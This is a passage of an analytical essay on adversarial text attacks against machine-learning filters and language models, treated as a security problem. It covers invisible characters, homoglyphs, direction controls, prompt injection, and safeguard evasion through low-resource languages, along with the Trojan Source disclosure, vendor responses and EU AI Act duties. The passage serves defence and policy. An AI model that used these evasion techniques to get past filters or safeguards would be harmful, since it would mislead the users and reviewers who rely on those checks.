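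They also described Facebook's spam detection system, which combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, so few messages reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system doesn't respond instantly, which makes it harder for spammers to learn from each attempt. A spammer has to get past every layer, whereas most researchers test a single model.

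The same argument appears in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects intruders in computer networks, also says there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients. It considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

But most attacks on text in this field don't need gradients. In the 2026 phishing campaign that Microsoft reported, the sender just put an invisible character inside certain words. This was both an adversarial text attack and the kind of simple tactic Apruzzese and colleagues describe. If simple changes work, more people can make them, so a company has more reason to check for them. The objection is stronger as advice on priorities. Microsoft's other checks flagged over 99% of those emails, so a company may gain more from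 several cheap checks than from one model trained to resist sophisticated attacks.

The search of the incident database found no incidents, but this is weaker evidence because people can record only what they notice, and imperceptible changes are meant to go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

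### The objection that attackers can't make unlimited queries

In laboratory studies, attackers can often query a model as many times as they like. To find out how realistic this is, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. The table shows how many queries they said outsiders could submit to their systems.

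| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with published black-box attacks, most of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few companies set a limit in that range. They conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. But about 15.5% of respondents allowed unlimited queries, and Boucher's search, which needed roughly 350 queries per text, would have been possible on 24% to 29% of the systems.

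An attacker may need only a few test queries, since Boucher often succeeded within a try or two, and some of his changes that worked on one service also worked on another. Even if a company accepts no test queries, its email filter has to process messages from strangers. A phisher can open an account with the same email provider and check which of his messages arrive.

The survey covered all kinds of AI and took place in 2023, before AI assistants were common in offices, so its percentages may not fit today's text systems. They do show that attackers' access varies greatly between companies. Outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack in 34.6% of cases, but could also obtain the model itself, which a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1%.

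### The objection that robustness costs too much

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advise most companies against building robust models. They report that training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and that the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

They calculate when this loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when

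z = A × p

If normal accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may be impossible to recover. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation becomes

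z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

For k = 10 and the same values of A and p, z is about 8.7 percentage points, so a robust model with 86.3% accuracy would be just as good. A company can't tell whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy unless it knows how often attackers strike and how much harm each successful attack does.

Some defences also have much smaller drawbacks than a robust model. In the test by Bitton and colleagues, for example, normalization did not lower the score on unaltered texts. If a defence does not lower that score, even rare attacks can justify using it, provided it takes little computing power to run.

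Raff and colleagues distinguish the security of a whole system from the robustness of its model. They suggest that companies defend against attackers by restricting who can use the model, replacing it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. They also rate black-box and grey-box evasion, the category that includes most attacks on text filters, as "realistic". In the peer-reviewed version, published two years later, Raff and colleagues (2025) still hold that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models but that some do.

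The harm to excluded users is harder to express in the formula. A normalizer that damages Persian text may not lower the average English score, so a company can detect the problem only by measuring errors separately for each language and script.

Leaving languages out of security tests doesn't solve the problem either. Lent and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past a model's safety features by writing in languages for which it had little training data. They say a language model is only as secure as its weakest link. Yet 97% of the 80 security papers they examined included English, and only one covered a language with very few resources, Tibetan.

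### What changes when a company treats it as security

A security team starts with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For an email filter, the team might assume a sender who wants his message to remain readable, can use many addresses and can check whether a message arrived, but can't see the filter's score. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover the whole system and include the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal might prefer the faster method, but researchers who count only queries would call it less effective.

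A security test also differs from a quality test because the testers can attack the finished defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and defeated seven of them. These seven had made the gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that later tests found flaws in most of the past decade's seemingly effective defences, and warn that research on language models may repeat this pattern. A developer who tests only against known attacks may therefore spend money on a defence that new attacks soon defeat.

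Security teams also need a way to receive reports from outsiders, set deadlines for fixes and record what happened. Most software companies already have such procedures.

### The disclosure of Trojan Source

Boucher reported similar text attacks to makers of programming tools and makers of language models, which allows an unusually close comparison. *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, describes the attack of the same name on programming tools. The attack makes a program's source code look different to a person than to the compiler, the software that turns the code into a working program.

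Source code contains comments, which are notes that the compiler ignores. An attacker can put characters that control text direction inside a comment, so that the screen displays parts of the line in a different order. A security check may then look like a command when the compiler treats it as part of the comment. A colleague reviewing the code would approve a program that lacks the check. This could affect many companies at once, because they often build their products from the same public code.

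Boucher discovered the attack in June 2021 and found that it worked in almost every modern programming language he tested. Between 25 July and 4 August he reported it to 13 companies and open-source projects. He gave them time to prepare fixes before publishing it on 1 November, 99 days after the first report. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

Some organizations used outside firms to sort incoming reports, and these firms often replied within hours but dismissed the attack because it didn't match a familiar type of flaw. Boucher usually got further when he asked for one of the company's own employees to review the report. Nine of the 13 organizations had programmes that pay for reports, and five paid him a total of $11,232.

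In September he asked for help from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports. It gave the affected organizations a shared message board and brought the number of organizations notified in advance to 19. In October he obtained two CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software vulnerabilities, and noticed that recipients were more attentive once he quoted the numbers.

Boucher writes in his summary that the disclosure led to patches for "dozens" of products, but he names 11 in his detailed account. GitHub, where programmers share code, began to display a warning about direction controls. The editor Visual Studio Code made them visible, and the makers of the Rust compiler released a warning on the day of publication. Many of these fixes followed the advice in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) that code editors and websites should display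 a symbol or warning where such characters occur.

Not everyone accepted responsibility. Oracle, which maintains the Java language, closed the report as "Not a Bug" and said that code review tools should detect the deception. Boucher points out that makers of code editors could just as easily blame the languages.

The companies that did act fixed the flaw because someone could exploit it, though they had little evidence of real attacks. GitHub searched more than a billion changes to public code for suspicious direction controls and found 7,444 matches, of which 98.8% were false alarms. The rest included deliberately obscured code, but Boucher doesn't identify a confirmed attack on a software project.

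### How machine-learning vendors responded

Boucher had also notified the makers of the language models he had successfully attacked with invisible characters, homoglyphs and direction controls, and had suggested defences. He wrote that more than two years later they had changed almost nothing. The exception was Google Translate, which apparently now resisted homoglyphs and invisible characters but not direction controls.

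He offers several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money, operating-system developers are more used to releasing urgent fixes than data scientists are, and a company's security and machine-learning teams may each expect the other to deal with the problem. The first is a weak excuse here, because a company can remove invisible characters from the text before it reaches the model, without retraining the model.

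The comparison isn't entirely fair to the vendors, because some of the difference may come from how Boucher reported the flaws. He sent the language-model reports to contacts at the companies instead of their reward programmes, because he assumed the programmes wouldn't cover flaws in machine learning. The Trojan Source reports had a public deadline, CVE numbers and the help of CERT/CC.

Vendors have since become more willing to treat some text attacks as security flaws. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, which could have exposed its customers' data, before the researchers published it. But when LayerX reported that assistants were calling a dangerous page safe, most of the companies it told rejected the report. This suggests that vendors are more willing to fix flaws that expose data than flaws that produce wrong answers, although a wrong answer can also cost the user money.

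### How researchers report what they find

Researchers can't expect vendors to fix flaws that nobody reports. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language processing, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that none reported carrying out a coordinated disclosure and 41 didn't discuss ethics.

Some of the researchers may have notified vendors without saying so in their papers. Many attacked older open models such as BERT, for which it may be unclear who would receive a report or fix the flaw. The sample came from language-processing venues, so it is weak evidence about papers at security conferences, where disclosure is more common. Lent and colleagues mention one positive example from outside their sample, in which researchers reported a flaw to OpenAI and waited for the company to reduce the risk before publishing.

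They recommend giving those affected 60 to 90 days' notice and stating in the paper that they were notified. They also found that 36% of the papers had no usable public code. Keeping code private may slow criminals, but it also makes it harder for defenders to test their systems. A criminal with a profitable target can take the time to rebuild an attack from the paper's description, while a busy security team may not.

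### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Robustness" there mainly means resistance to errors and faults, while deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. The listed attacks include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, so EU law already treats adversarial text attacks on these systems as a security matter. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.

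The duty covers only some of the systems that attackers target. The Act's high-risk list includes software that filters job applications or helps judges research facts and law, so hidden text in a résumé or a court filing could fall under Article 15. Ordinary spam filters, search engines and translation services are not on the list. Providers who break the rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

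These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reports entered into force on 27 July 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Even then, the meaning of "appropriate" will be open to dispute, and Article 15 sets no maximum worst-case error.

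The other main texts are voluntary. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives companies and researchers common names for attacks and defences, but creates no legal duty. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, puts prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. According to the entry, a model can process an injected instruction that people can't see. The list binds a supplier only if a customer writes it into a contract.

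The Unicode Consortium publishes methods for detecting confusable characters and mixed scripts in Technical Standard 39. After Trojan Source, it set up a working group, which led to Technical Standard 55 on the safe handling of source code. A company can follow the main Unicode standard without adopting either. Both would help it check names and program code, but neither covers how to prepare a whole email or document for a language model.

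### Who bears the loss

If a translated invoice contains the wrong account number, the business that pays it may lose the money. If a filter misses a disguised threat, the recipient suffers the harm. In both cases the maker of the software may lose nothing unless customers leave, a contract makes it liable or a regulator steps in. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the person who could prevent it an externality. Boucher had expected large technology firms to deal with such harm themselves, since their own products use the vulnerable systems, but found that they largely were not.

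Users can't easily protect themselves against a change they can't see. A vendor can check for invisible characters and unexpected direction controls once for all its customers, with few drawbacks if it makes exceptions for scripts that need those characters. There is therefore a strong case that vendors have a duty to check, even where the law doesn't yet require it.

The case for requiring a model to withstand every reworded text is much weaker, because nobody knows how to build such a model. A vendor could reasonably be required to test its system against attackers who adapt, tell customers how often it failed, and accept reports of new flaws. The company that deploys the system has duties too, since it decides whether an assistant can send files or make payments. A bank or a large employer can demand test results before it buys a system. Job applicants and people who receive threats online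 have no contract with the vendor and usually don't know which software is in use, so they depend on regulators to demand test results on their behalf.
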